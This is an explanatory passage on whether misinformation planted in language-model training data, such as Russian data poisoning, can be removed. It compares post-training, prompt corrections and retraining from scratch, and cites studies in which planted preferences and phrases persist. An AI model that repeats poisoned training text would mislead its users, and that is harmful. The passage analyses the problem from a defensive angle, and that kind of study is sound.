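This limit has led to the stronger claim that only full retraining can remove text a model has absorbed. NewsGuard quotes Huw Dylan and Elena Grossfeld of King's College London, who warn that Russian data poisoning could cause "permanent distortions in the collective digital memory". Whether the damage is permanent depends on the goal, which may be to change the model's answers or to erase every trace of the text.

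A model's answers can be changed without full retraining. Raza and colleagues trained models to reject more false claims in about two hours on a single processor. That is a tiny fraction of what TildeOpen's pretraining took, though Raza's models were also much smaller. In Graf and colleagues' experiments with planted text, ordinary post-training removed most of a larger model's planted preference. A correction in the prompt can change an answer without any training.

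None of these results shows that the false text is gone from the model. A model may reject a claim when asked about it directly, yet still use it in another task or complete the original passage word for word. Further training can also damage a model. One set of models could no longer answer simple yes-or-no questions after being trained on corrections to false claims about capital cities. To be sure that a document has no influence on a model, a developer would have to retrain the model from scratch without it.

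Retraining a model from scratch helps only if the new corpus leaves out the misinformation. Developers would have to find copies on mainstream sites, translations, and old captures in Common Crawl. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in GPT-3 and was still there in GPT-4o, even though OpenAI says it trains each new generation from scratch.
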